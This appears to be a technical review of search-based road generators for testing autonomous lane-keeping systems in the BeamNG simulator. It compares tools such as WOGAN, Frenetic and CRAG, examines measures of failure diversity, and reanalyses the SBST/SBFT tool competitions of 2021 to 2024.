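| Largest share of the car outside, average over the last 80% of roads | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Median difference between failing roads | 16.4 | 16.9 | 11.5 |

WOGAN found 3.6 times as many failures as random generation. Both used five curvature values, so the gain comes from the search. WOGAN's lead over Frenetic is smaller (*p* = 0.02) and may depend on the failure threshold, which required more than 95% of the car to be outside the lane. On a typical Frenetic road, more of the car left the lane than on a typical WOGAN road, but fewer Frenetic roads passed the threshold. With a lower threshold, Frenetic might have found more failures than WOGAN.

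Frenetic's gain over random generation is harder to interpret because its roads have more than three times as many points. Longer random roads were harder for BeamNG.AI in the later experiments, so random roads as long as Frenetic's might have produced more than 8.7 failures. Longer roads also take longer to drive, which is one reason Frenetic simulated the fewest roads.

WOGAN's failing roads resemble one another more than those of the other two generators. Peltomäki and colleagues note that Frenetic's roads naturally vary more because they have more points. But random generation, like WOGAN, used five values per road, and its failures were still more varied than WOGAN's.

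### Which part of WOGAN does the work

Peltomäki and Porres later tested the trained generator on new roads it produced, rather than on those it had tried while learning. They drew 300 roads from it, with the predictor still filtering them, and compared these with 300 random roads. They sorted the failing roads into groups of similar shape.

| Curvature values per road | Groups of failures, random | Groups of failures, WOGAN |
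|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 9 | 7.0 | 14.3 |

WOGAN has a clear advantage, but it used more drives than the table shows. Training had already taken 300 drives, so WOGAN used 600 in total and the random baseline used 300. However, the table also leaves out the failures that WOGAN found during training. A trained generator is worthwhile when a team wants to draw new roads repeatedly, for instance to prepare tests on a real track. Peltomäki and Porres also suggest retraining it after a change to the driving software, which may take less work than starting again.

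They also tested how much each component of WOGAN contributes. For this they used a much faster model, taken from the road generator AmbieGen, that treats the road as a line and the car as a point following it. For roads with seven curvature values, the hardest quarter of random roads scored 0.317 or lower. The corresponding figure for roads from WOGAN's generator was 0.285 without the predictor's filter and 0.184 with it. The generative network on its own was therefore little better than drawing roads at random, and most of the improvement came from predicting which roads would be hard and simulating only those.

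This suggests a simpler tool that would draw random curvature values, train the same small predictor and simulate only the roads predicted to be hard. It would need neither a critic nor a generator, and it would be a harder baseline for WOGAN to beat than unfiltered random roads. Peltomäki and Porres report that filtering with the predictor also removes easy tests from random proposals, but they publish no results for this combination on roads.

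A filter can also make failures harder to find. On a test of an engine's fuel control, WOGAN found a failure in 42% of runs, compared with 90% for random sampling and 96% for WOGAN's generator without the filter. The predictor was too inaccurate for tests close to failure. Something similar could happen on roads if the score doesn't distinguish near misses from safe drives. WOGAN's score depends on the share of the car outside the lane, so every drive in which the car stays inside gets the same score of 1, however close it comes to the line. Training the predictor on the lane margin instead would let it distinguish these drives.

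How much a search helps also depends on how rare failures are. On the fast model, Peltomäki and Porres set the limit so that random roads would seldom fail. With five curvature values, random generation found a failure in 22% of runs and WOGAN in 88%. With nine values, both found a failure in every run, but WOGAN's failures fell into 10.8 groups on average, compared with 3.3 for random generation.

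### CRAG and combinations of road shapes

CRAG, by Paolo Arcaini and Ahmet Cetinkaya, starts with systematic coverage and then searches for concrete roads. Biagiola and colleagues describe its core as a combinatorial model whose parameters set the lengths and curvatures of a road. Such models are based on the idea that many failures depend on only a few conditions, so a tester can cover all small combinations of conditions without trying every full combination. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool that applies this to whole traffic scenes, calls it *k*-way testing. With *k* = 2, every pair of values for any two parameters must occur in at least one test.

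A small example shows how to build a generator on this principle. The values are invented, and CRAG's own parameters may differ. A road has two segments, and each can be a left bend, a straight or a right bend, with a length of 15, 25 or 35 metres. Bends have a curvature of 0.06. Four parameters with three values each give 81 possible roads, but nine are enough to cover every pair:

| Road | First segment | Second segment |
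|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, 15 m | Left, 15 m |
| 2 | Left, 25 m | Straight, 25 m |
| 3 | Left, 35 m | Right, 35 m |
| 4 | Straight, 15 m | Straight, 35 m |
| 5 | Straight, 25 m | Right, 15 m |
| 6 | Straight, 35 m | Left, 25 m |
| 7 | Right, 15 m | Right, 25 m |
| 8 | Right, 25 m | Left, 35 m |
| 9 | Right, 35 m | Straight, 15 m |

A set of roads that covers all pairs of parameter values includes every kind of first segment with every kind of second segment, every length with every direction, and so on. The time saved by simulating only these roads, rather than every combination, grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with three values each give 59,049 roads, which would take about 27 days at 40 seconds per road. Fewer than 20 roads cover all the pairs, which takes less than a quarter of an hour.

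For larger models, a greedy method builds the list. The program lists the pairs that no road covers yet, generates perhaps 50 random roads, and adds the one that covers the most missing pairs. It repeats this until every pair is covered. If the program drops a road because it crosses itself, the list may no longer cover that road's pairs, so the program has to place them on other roads. *ComOpT* handles impossible combinations with logical rules, for example that a car can't turn left where the road is straight. A road generator can use similar rules to exclude sequences of bends that form a loop.

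Covering all pairs of values can miss failures that need three conditions. Suppose the car fails only when a 35-metre right bend leads straight into a left bend. No road in the table has this combination, since the 35-metre right bend on road 9 leads into a straight. Covering all combinations of three values would take 27 roads. A search can find the failure in fewer drives by starting from road 8, on which a 25-metre right bend leads into a left bend. If the car comes close to the line on that road, lengthening the first bend will probably bring it closer, and a few more drives will lead to the failure.

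CRAG's second stage takes the roads with the smallest lane margins, changes their lengths and curvatures slightly, simulates the results and keeps the improvements. The first stage gives it starting points from every part of the space, whereas a genetic algorithm depends on its random starting roads. CRAG found the most failures for both drivers in the 2023 contest, but none of the six entries was a random generator. The result can't show how much of CRAG's success came from each of its coverage, its search, and the lengths and curvatures its designers allowed.

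### Paths through a state machine: EvoMBT

*EvoMBT at the SBFT 2023 Tool Competition* (Ferdous, Hung and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to cover road shapes systematically. The tool generates tests from an extended finite state machine, which is a diagram of states and the permitted steps between them, together with variables and conditions. For roads, a state could be the direction in which the road points so far, and a step could add a straight piece or a bend, so that a path through the diagram describes a road. The variables could hold the current position, and a condition could forbid any step that leaves the map.

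EvoMBT uses search algorithms to find sets of paths that cover the model, for example by including each permitted step at least once. A program can check this coverage without running a simulation, and the conditions exclude invalid roads from the start. All of EvoMBT's roads in the 2023 contest were valid, compared with just over half of WOGAN's. But a set of roads that covers the model may include few hard ones. Under this kind of coverage, a sharp bend after a long straight and the same bend after a short straight may count as the same case, although the car may reach them at quite different speeds.

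### RIGAA, AmbieGenVAE and OptAngle

RIGAA, by Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, uses reinforcement learning to improve the starting point of an evolutionary search. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take next. Here it can build a road piece by piece and is rewarded for roads that are valid and hard to drive. Once trained, it supplies roads for the search's first population. A search that starts from purely random roads spends its first generations on roads that are far too easy, which wastes a lot of time when each one takes half a minute to simulate.

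The training itself may need thousands of roads. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 drives in BeamNG.tech would take more than three days, whereas AmbieGen's simplified model evaluated 300 random roads in about a second. Such a model makes the training practical, but it treats the car as a point following a line, so some roads on which the point fails will be easy for a simulated car. Evolution in the full simulator can correct for this if the first population also contains some random roads.

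AmbieGenVAE searches over the codes of a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks, one of which compresses a road into a short list of numbers while the other reconstructs the road from the list. The training minimises

reconstruction error + ½ × sum of (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The first network gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and the second network takes a random draw around the mean as its input. The second part of the formula is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, so it pulls the codes of all roads into one compact cloud without large gaps.

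AmbieGenVAE and WOGAN both use a network that turns codes into roads. AmbieGenVAE's network is an autoencoder, which can finish training before the first drive because it needs only example roads, not driving results. An ordinary genetic algorithm then searches the codes. WOGAN has to retrain its network throughout the test, but this shifts the network towards producing hard roads, whereas the autoencoder's codes mix hard and easy roads as the examples did.

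OptAngle searches directly over the angles of a road's segments and uses no learned code. If its segments all have the same length, it can reach much the same roads as Frenetic. MultiSim also varies the lengths, so it can put a long straight before a sharp bend without needing several numbers to describe the straight.

### Road networks instead of single roads

Apart from the road networks in Müller's thesis, almost all this work concerns a single road without junctions. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier generators produced either simple components without a complete road network or complete networks made of simple components. Their tool, *RoadGen*, connects eight types of adjustable component into larger road layouts. It is designed to produce varied layouts and shapes and does not search for failures, but a search could mutate its parameters.

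This approach would test a lane-keeping system on realistic transitions, such as a bend after a junction or a change in the number of lanes. The tester would have to define which lane the car should follow at each junction, because otherwise a car that drives well along the wrong branch would count as a failure.

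## Counting different failures

Once a generator has found a bend on which the car leaves its lane, it can produce dozens of failures from that bend by moving a distant control point or lengthening the straight before the bend. Each new road adds one to the count. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reports that OptAngle found an average of 167 failures of BeamNG.AI in three hours, four times as many as CRAG, but that OptAngle's failures were the least varied among the three competing tools. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports a similar result outside road testing. It compares programs that look for inputs on which a trained agent crashes. MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they were mostly similar.

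### Same road, same driving or same fault

Two failures can be alike in the shape of the road, in the way the car drove, or in the fault that caused them. Road shape is the easiest to compare because it needs only the points that define each road, while comparing the driving needs the log of each drive. Developers mostly want to know about faults, since one repair should remove every failure with the same cause, but the fault can't be read directly from the road or the log.

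A road's shape does not necessarily identify the fault that caused a failure. BeamNG.AI may leave the lane on a left-hand bend and an S-bend for the same reason, such as braking too late. DAVE-2 may fail on two identical bends for different reasons, turning too late on one and steering badly on the other because the car's shadow falls across the lane markings.

The invented example below lists nine failures found by two generators, A and B. Each row covers the 30 metres of road before the point where the car left its lane and the 30 metres after it, divided into six 10-metre pieces. The numbers show how many degrees each piece turns, with left turns positive. Steering deviation is the standard deviation of the steering angle over the same 60 metres.

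| Failure | Turn of each piece | Maximum curvature | Steering deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0, 0, 36, 36, 0, 0 | 0.063 | 22° |
| A2 | 0, 0, 36, 36, 0, 0 | 0.063 | 24° |
| A3 | 0, 0, 36, 36, 0, 0 | 0.063 | 26° |
| A4 | 0, 36, 36, 0, 0, 0 | 0.063 | 29° |
| A5 | 0, 18, 18, 18, 18, 0 | 0.031 | 12° |
| B1 | 0, 0, 36, 36, 0, 0 | 0.063 | 23° |
| B2 | 0, 18, 18, 18, 18, 0 | 0.031 | 13° |
| B3 | 0, 36, 36, −36, −36, 0 | 0.063 | 58° |
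| B4 | 36, 36, −36, −36, 0, 0 | 0.063 | 52° |

A had more failures than B, five to four. But A's failures occurred on only two kinds of road, a sharp left-hand bend and a long gentle one, while B's occurred on both of these and on an S-bend.

### Distances between road segments

The 2021 contest measured variety by comparing road shapes. Panichella and colleagues cut out the 60 metres around each failure and computed

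sparseness = (sum over all failures *i* of the largest distance from *i* to any other failure) / number of failures

using the weighted Levenshtein distance from DeepJanus. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example here uses an unweighted version that allows only insertions and deletions. A1 is then 2 from A4, 4 from the S-bend B3 and 8 from the gentle bend A5.

There are several ways to turn these distances into one number. Klikovits, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, list sparseness and four others. One can add up the distances between all pairs, or average them. Distance entropy links all the failures into a tree with the smallest possible total length. It then computes −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each link's share of the total. Weitzman's measure builds up a value *V* for a set *S* one failure at a time:

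*V*(*S*) = largest value, over all *i* in *S*, of [*V*(*S* without *i*) + distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour in *S*]

| Calculation | A | B | A with ten more copies of A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all distances | 38 | 34 | 138 |
| Average distance | 3.8 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Sparseness | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Distance entropy | 0.72 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Weitzman's measure | 10 | 14 | 10 |

A scores higher on the sum because it has more failures, and adding ten copies of an old failure more than triples the sum. An ordinary sum over pairs is therefore sensitive to duplicates, although Klikovits and colleagues write that summing is not. Averaging has the opposite problem, since a generator's score falls when it finds an old failure again.

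A and B have equal sparseness. A5 is far from everything else A found, so each of the four left-hand bends also gets a large distance. A tool that finds only a few failures can therefore score well. In 2021, Swat, which draws random sequences of road segments, averaged fewer than three failures per run and still had high sparseness.

Distance entropy and Weitzman's measure both rank B higher and don't count the copies. But Weitzman's measure is slow to compute for large sets. Distance entropy is zero for any two failures, however different, because it measures how length is spread across a tree's links, and two failures are joined by only one link.

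A tester can also merge all failures closer together than some threshold and count what is left. With a threshold of 1, A has three different failures and B has four. With a threshold of 3, they have two and three. With a threshold of 5, the S-bends merge with the left-hand bend and both have two. The tester therefore needs to justify the threshold. The median distance that Blattner and colleagues used to pick varied roads needs no threshold, but it can't reveal near copies unless they make up about half the set. The median distance between their generated roads and the training roads averaged 0.6, which suggests variety, but the nearest training road was on average only 0.15 away, close enough to count as a duplicate under their rule.

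### Cells on a feature map

Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues (2022), in *SBST Tool Competition 2022*, considered simple distances between roads inadequate for capturing how a car drives. They switched to a feature map, a grid whose axes are measurable properties of a road or a drive, and counted the cells that contain at least one failure. Their map had ten intervals for steering deviation and ten for direction coverage, which is the number of compass directions the road takes. In 2023, Biagiola and colleagues added maximum curvature and the car's average position in its lane, which made a map of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 cells. They scored each run of a tool by

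relative coverage = cells that the tool reached in this run / cells that all tools reached in all their runs

The table places the nine failures on a map of curvature (0 to 0.1) and steering deviation (0° to 100°), with one run per generator. The result depends on the size of the map's cells.

| Grid | Cells reached by A | By B | By both together | Relative coverage, A | Relative coverage, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
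| 10 × 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 20 × 20 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 40 × 40 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

On the finest grid, each of A's four left-hand bends falls in its own cell, so coverage equals the raw count of failures and A wins.

The map used in the 2023 contest had 10,000 cells and was probably too fine to register repeated failures. For DAVE-2, dividing each tool's average number of failures by its relative coverage gives between 67 and 71 for all six tools, so coverage was nearly proportional to the number of failures. (This assumes that the ranking table has the columns for the two drivers swapped, as the contest's other results suggest.) The runs produced 73 failures of DAVE-2 in total, which would have filled about 71 cells. Biagiola and colleagues took the similar trend in coverage and counts as a sign that the tools had found quite diverse failures, but a grid too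 fine to register repeats would produce the same trend. The map can still reveal repetition on a large scale, as it did in 2024, when OptAngle's 167 failures per run covered fewer than half as many cells as CRAG's 41.

### The 30-metre window

To count different failures, all four contests from 2021 to 2024 used only the 30 metres of road on either side of each failure. Panichella and colleagues wanted the stretch before the failure to show the car's most recent actions, and the stretch after it to show the driver's planned path.

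A different window would change the count. If the road in A2 had another sharp bend starting 35 metres after the failure, a window of 50 metres on either side would include it. The steering deviation would then rise from 24° to perhaps 45°, and A would reach three cells of the 10 × 10 map instead of two. With only 10 metres on either side, the S-bend in B4 would look like a single right-hand bend.

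The 30-metre window also covers less time for a faster driver, 1.5 seconds at 70 km/h compared with 4.3 seconds at 25 km/h. BeamNG.AI needs about 45 metres to slow from 70 to 38 km/h before a bend if it brakes at a moderate 0.3 *g*, so a decision to brake too late can fall outside the window. None of the four features measures speed either, so the map can't directly separate a car that arrived too fast from one that steered badly.

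### Clusters and entropy

Biagiola and Klikovits also grouped the failures into clusters, which depend on the failures instead of a fixed grid. They pooled the failures of all tools and runs for one driver, and reduced the four features to two numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then divided the points into *K* groups with K-means. This method places *K* centres and repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves the centres, until nothing changes.

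They chose *K* with the Silhouette score. For each point this is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other points in its own group and *b* the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The best number of groups, *K*\*, has the highest average *s*. Two scores follow from it:

cluster coverage = clusters that contain a failure by the tool / *K*\*

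normalised entropy = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ / log₂ *K*\*

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of the tool's failures that fall in cluster *j*. Entropy is 1 if the failures are spread evenly over all clusters and 0 if they are all in one. The contest combined everything into

diversity = 0.5 × relative coverage + 0.25 × cluster coverage + 0.25 × normalised entropy

The example has only two features, so it doesn't need UMAP. If one cell of the 10 × 10 map counts as one unit of distance, the Silhouette score is highest for three clusters, at 0.88. The clusters are the sharp left-hand bends, the gentle bends and the S-bends. A covers two of the three, with an entropy of 0.46 because four of its five failures are in one cluster. B covers all three, with an entropy of 0.95.

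Clusters don't always correspond to kinds of failure that a person would recognise. Failures that fall in *m* of the *K*\* clusters can have a normalised entropy of at most log *m* / log *K*\*. For BeamNG.AI in 2024, AmbieGenVAE covered 26% of the clusters with an entropy of 0.70, which is possible only if there were more than 70 clusters. A flat two-lane road seems unlikely to produce 70 distinct kinds of failure, so the clustering probably split up gradual variation. For DAVE-2 there can't have been more than six clusters, because AmbieGenVAE's 2.3 failures per run covered 35% of them.

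### When another generator joins

Suppose a third generator, C, finds two failures on sharp bends where the car swerves wildly, with steering deviations of 300° and 310°. These values are plausible because the steering axis of the 2022 contest's map reached 458. The organiser has to extend the steering axis of the 10 × 10 map to 310°. C's failures are then so far from the rest that the Silhouette score is higher for two clusters (0.92), one with C's failures and one with all the others, than for four (0.90).

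| Score | A, before C | B, before C | A, after C | B, after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative coverage | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Cluster coverage | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined diversity | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Adding C halves B's score, and the cluster scores no longer distinguish A from B, although both found exactly the same failures as before. The order on the 40 × 40 grid also changes. A led B by five cells to four, but on the stretched axis three of A's left-hand bends share a cell, so B leads by four to three.

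A newcomer can also change the order on a fixed grid if the organiser adds up scores for two drivers, as Biagiola and colleagues did in 2023. Suppose A and B have relative coverage of 0.67 and 1.00 with the first driver. With the second, A reaches three cells and B reaches a different one, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. A leads by 1.42 to 1.25. A newcomer then finds twelve new cells with the second driver only, which raises the total for that driver from four cells to sixteen. A's combined score falls to 0.85 and B's to 1.06, so B now leads.

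Scores from different years are therefore not comparable, even for the same tool with the same driver. Counts of cells on a map with fixed, published axes would be comparable if the drivers and failure rules also stayed the same.

### Whether varied roads produce varied driving

Measures of road shape are useful only if more varied roads make the car behave in more varied ways. Klikovits and colleagues found no earlier test of this assumption. Their 2022 paper is a registered report, a study plan that researchers publish before they run the analysis.

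The data came from the 2022 contest and covered more than 97,000 roads, each with the log of a drive by BeamNG.AI or DAVE-2. Some roads were random, and the others came from AmbieGen, WOGAN and Frenetic. The plan covered 47 measures of road diversity. Of these, 45 combine one of nine distances between roads with one of the five calculations described above. One of the nine is the Fréchet distance. If one car drives along each of two roads, and both can go at any speed, this distance is the smallest possible value of the largest gap between them. The other two measures don't compare pairs of roads. One is the area a rubber band would enclose if stretched around all the roads.

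The study planned to draw 100 random sets of roads at each of four sizes (10, 20, 50 and 100). It would describe each drive with 20 numbers: the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the car's speed, acceleration, braking, steering and position in the lane. The distances between drives on these numbers would give the behavioural diversity of a set. BeamNG.AI should drive roads of the same shape alike whatever their heading, but DAVE-2 gets different images because the sun and the car's shadow are in different places. The study therefore planned to analyse DAVE-2's roads twice, once as they were and once after rotating them into alignment.

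Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues published the results under the same title in June 2026, with 53 measures instead of 47. Road diversity correlated strongly with behavioural diversity. The feature map had the highest correlation, 0.95, and took very little time to compute. Distance entropy and summing were the best ways to combine distances. The correlations also held for sets of roads with different lengths, so testers don't need to correct for length.

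For two very different drivers on flat, sunny roads, varied roads produce varied driving. The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether the 0.95 correlation describes sets of one size or all sizes together. A set of 100 roads will usually fill more cells and show more behaviour than a set of 10, whatever the shapes of the roads, so combining sizes would by itself raise the correlation.

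The study also sampled from all roads, including those on which the car kept its lane. A random sample of 97,000 roads contains few copies, which may be why summing did well. A list of failures from a search can contain many copies, and repetition then raises the sum, as the example showed. Varied driving also doesn't imply varied faults, because a single fault, such as braking too late, can make a car leave its lane in many ways.

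### Grouping failures by cause

Some recent methods come closer to grouping failures by cause, though most of them were designed for cars in traffic. *Dynasto* (2026) looks for collisions with another vehicle. It compares the relative positions and speeds of the two vehicles over the last few time steps before each collision, and removes collisions that are too similar to another. The similarity threshold is based on about 100 scenarios that people had sorted into similar and distinct ones, which is better than choosing a number by feel. It then clusters the remaining collisions by traffic events, since two cars that cut in at slightly different offsets can look unrelated in the raw numbers. A version for lane-keeping could use the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading and its speed over the last few seconds. This would include speed, which the contests' features leave out, but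 it would still group failures by behaviour rather than by cause.

*Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from one failure and an explanation of it, and generates new scenarios that should fail for the same reason. It attributes a new failure to the same root cause only if the type of violation is compatible, for instance another lane departure, and the log of the drive matches the pattern of the original. Counting distinct faults would need a similar rule. But the rule is only as reliable as the initial explanation, which may come from manual inspection, logs or a language model.

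Research on bugs in driving software provides ready-made categories. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), Garcia and colleagues sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, into 13 root causes. Such categories suit programs made of separate components. DAVE-2 has none, so a tester can't assign its failures to perception or control.

Statistics over many roads can suggest causes. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that the roads that reveal failures tend to be short, with straight stretches and occasional curves. The car may be speeding up on the straights and reaching the curves too fast, but other explanations also fit.

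*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* also describes ROCAS, a tool that finds causes by rerunning a scenario with different software settings and physical conditions. This would suit lane-keeping, because the simulator can replay any failing road. A tester could repeat each drive with a lower speed limit, with different light and with another driver at the same speed, then group the failures that disappear under the same change. If all nine failures in the example disappeared only at the lower speed, A and B might well have found the same single fault, even though B scored far better on several of the measures above.

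In 2023, CRAG found 43 failures of BeamNG.AI per run. Trying three such changes on each failure would take about 130 drives, or nearly an hour and a half at 40 seconds each, which is half as long as the run itself. Grouping the failures would still need some judgement, because a lower speed makes almost every bend easier, including those on which the car failed for another reason.

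## The test-generator competitions of 2021 to 2024

Research groups usually test their road generators with their own speed limit, time limit and failure rule, so their published failure counts are hard to compare. From 2021 to 2024, a yearly contest ran competing generators under the same conditions. The host was SBST, a workshop on search-based software testing that became SBFT in 2023 to include fuzz testing, which means running programs on many random or altered inputs. The workshop already ran a contest for tools that write tests for Java programs. In *Search-Based Software Testing Tool Competition 2021*, Panichella, Gambi and colleagues (2021) presented the road contest as a new branch, which they ran with the makers of BeamNG.tech.

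Every contest used that simulator and a map of 200 by 200 metres. The other settings changed from year to year.

| Year | Driver | Speed limit | Out-of-bounds tolerance | Time per run | Runs per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | BeamNG.AI | None | 0.95 | 5 h | 5 |
| 2021 | BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 | 2 h | 10 |
| 2022 | BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 | 1 h generating, 2 h driving | 10 |
| 2022 | DAVE-2 | 35 km/h | 0.10 | 1 h generating, 2 h driving | 10 |
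| 2023 | BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 | 3 h | 6 |
| 2023 | DAVE-2 | 25 km/h | 0.10 | 3 h | 5 |
| 2024 | BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 | 3 h | 6 |
| 2024 | DAVE-2 | 25 km/h | 0.10 | 3 h | 6 |

### 2021: five tools and no official winner

Four teams entered five tools. Frenetic came from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, Swat from Polytechnique Montréal, and Deeper from a group that included Mälardalen University in Sweden. TU Graz entered two versions of a genetic algorithm that searched over Bézier curves. GABExploit was designed to find as many failures as possible, and GABExplore to find roads with unusual features.

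Frenetic and GABExploit each found at least ten times as many failures of BeamNG.AI as the other tools, which averaged fewer than two per run with the 70 km/h limit and fewer than three without it. GABExploit found more than 80 failures in some runs, sometimes more than 120, but none in others, although the same group had earlier reported at least one failing road in every trial of its algorithm. Frenetic's results varied little between runs. Its failures had the highest sparseness in both set-ups, and it found the most cases in which the car entered the opposite lane. However, more than a quarter of its roads were invalid, compared with at most 11% for any other tool.

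Panichella and colleagues published no combined score and named no winner. They intended the two-hour set-up to show how the tools behave early on and the five-hour one to show how they behave in the long run, but the set-ups also differ in speed limit and tolerance. GABExplore's sparseness doubled in the longer runs, which they had expected because the tool explicitly promotes varied roads. The driver is also more reckless without a speed limit, which may have contributed, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the longer running time.

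### 2022: points for speed and validity

The second contest drew six tools. AmbieGen was a successor to Swat, AdaFrenetic and FreneticV extended Frenetic, and WOGAN, EvoMBT and GenRL were new. DAVE-2, a neural network, joined BeamNG.AI as a driver. It had learned to drive at low speed (Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh, 2022, *AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition*), so the organisers limited it to 35 km/h. They also lowered the tolerance to 0.1 because slow driving makes failures harder to cause.

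In *SBST Tool Competition 2022*, Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues (2022) based 60% of each tool's score on how varied its failures were, measured by coverage of a feature map. Another 20% depended on how fast the tool proposed roads, and the remaining 20% on the share of its roads that were valid. The table adds up each tool's points for the two drivers.

| Tool | Varied failures (max. 1.2) | Speed (max. 0.4) | Valid roads (max. 0.4) | Total |
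|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.386 | 0.877 |
| WOGAN | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.176 | 0.776 |
| FreneticV | 0.347 | 0.002 | 0.400 | 0.749 |
| GenRL | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.400 | 0.448 |
| EvoMBT | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.416 |
| AdaFrenetic | 0.154 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.227 |

AmbieGen won with both drivers and would have won on varied failures alone. WOGAN came second because of its speed score, without which it would have had 0.480 to FreneticV's 0.747. WOGAN used only 2 to 3% of the hour to generate roads, but more than half of the roads it proposed were invalid, and the speed score counted those too. AmbieGen used much more of its hour to try out roads on a simplified model of a car, so that it would waste fewer drives in the simulator. The speed score penalised this, although a developer would want a tool to do it.

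The validity points had a similar flaw. EvoMBT earned 0.200 with DAVE-2 although its failures scored nothing for variety, while AdaFrenetic earned 0.044 with a few varied failures. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) point out in *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* that the contest software includes a fast validity check. A tool could run this check on its roads before submitting them and get a perfect validity score without improving its search.

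WOGAN found an average of 330 failures of BeamNG.AI per run, with a standard deviation of 56, and AmbieGen found 90, with a standard deviation of 12. But AmbieGen's failures covered more of the feature map, 0.585 compared with 0.46. With DAVE-2, AmbieGen found more failures than WOGAN, 15.3 compared with 3.1, and FreneticV found 11.1. Peltomäki and colleagues attribute WOGAN's low count to the measure it learns from, the share of the car outside the lane, which was often near zero when DAVE-2 drove a random road. They had also developed WOGAN mainly with BeamNG.AI.

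Another reason given for WOGAN's lower variety is that all its roads start out facing north. This is less convincing, because the organisers counted how many of 36 ten-degree compass sectors a road's segments point into. Turning a whole road changes which sectors it covers but hardly changes how many.

### 2023: the published scores and the failure counts

There were again six entrants: CRAG, RIGAA, WOGAN, EvoMBT, RoadSign and Spirale. Biagiola and colleagues dropped the points for speed and validity and ranked the tools only by relative coverage of a four-axis feature map. They summed each tool's scores for the two drivers.

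| Tool | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, DAVE-2 | Score printed for BeamNG.AI | Score printed for DAVE-2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.085 | 0.138 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

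CRAG won, ahead of RIGAA and WOGAN. However, the printed scores for BeamNG.AI and DAVE-2 don't fit the failure counts. RoadSign has a higher printed score than EvoMBT for BeamNG.AI, although it found fewer than a seventh as many failures. WOGAN has the third-best printed score for DAVE-2, although it found an average of 0.4 failures per run.

A simple check is to divide each tool's failures per run by its score. If no two failures in a run share a cell of the map, the result is the number of cells that all the tools together reached, so it must be the same for every tool.

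| Tool | BeamNG.AI, as printed | BeamNG.AI, columns swapped | DAVE-2, as printed | DAVE-2, columns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 509 | 314 | 43 | 71 |
| RIGAA | 514 | 333 | 46 | 71 |
| WOGAN | 3,800 | 356 | 6 | 67 |
| EvoMBT | 675 | 314 | 33 | 70 |
| RoadSign | 53 | 300 | 400 | 71 |
| Spirale | 267 | 267 | 67 | 67 |

With the columns swapped, the results for DAVE-2 are almost constant, and the small differences come from rounding. Dividing the six failure counts by 71 gives all six scores to three decimals.

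The printed DAVE-2 column also contradicts the failure counts. WOGAN found two failures of DAVE-2 in its five runs, so it reached at most 0.4 cells per run. Its score of 0.064 therefore implies that all the tools together reached no more than six cells. RoadSign found twelve failures, so at least one of its five runs reached a cell, and it averaged at least 0.2 cells per run. Its score of 0.006 therefore implies that all the tools together reached more than 30 cells.

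The contest's plots also suggest a swap, because the DAVE-2 coverage axis ends at 0.10, below the 0.138 printed for CRAG. The swap is still an inference from the published numbers, and Biagiola and colleagues do not mention one.

Swapping the columns leaves the ranking unchanged, because the final score is the sum of the two, but it changes the explanation for WOGAN's third place. Biagiola and colleagues attribute that rank mainly to good results with DAVE-2, but 0.064 of WOGAN's 0.070 points would come from BeamNG.AI, and it came fifth of six with DAVE-2.

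The coverage score also added little information beyond the failure counts. For DAVE-2 the two are proportional. For BeamNG.AI the ratio varies somewhat, and WOGAN needed about 13% more failures than CRAG for the same coverage, which suggests its failures were slightly more repetitive. But for each driver the tools rank in the same order by score as by failures, and adding up the raw failures gives the same final ranking.

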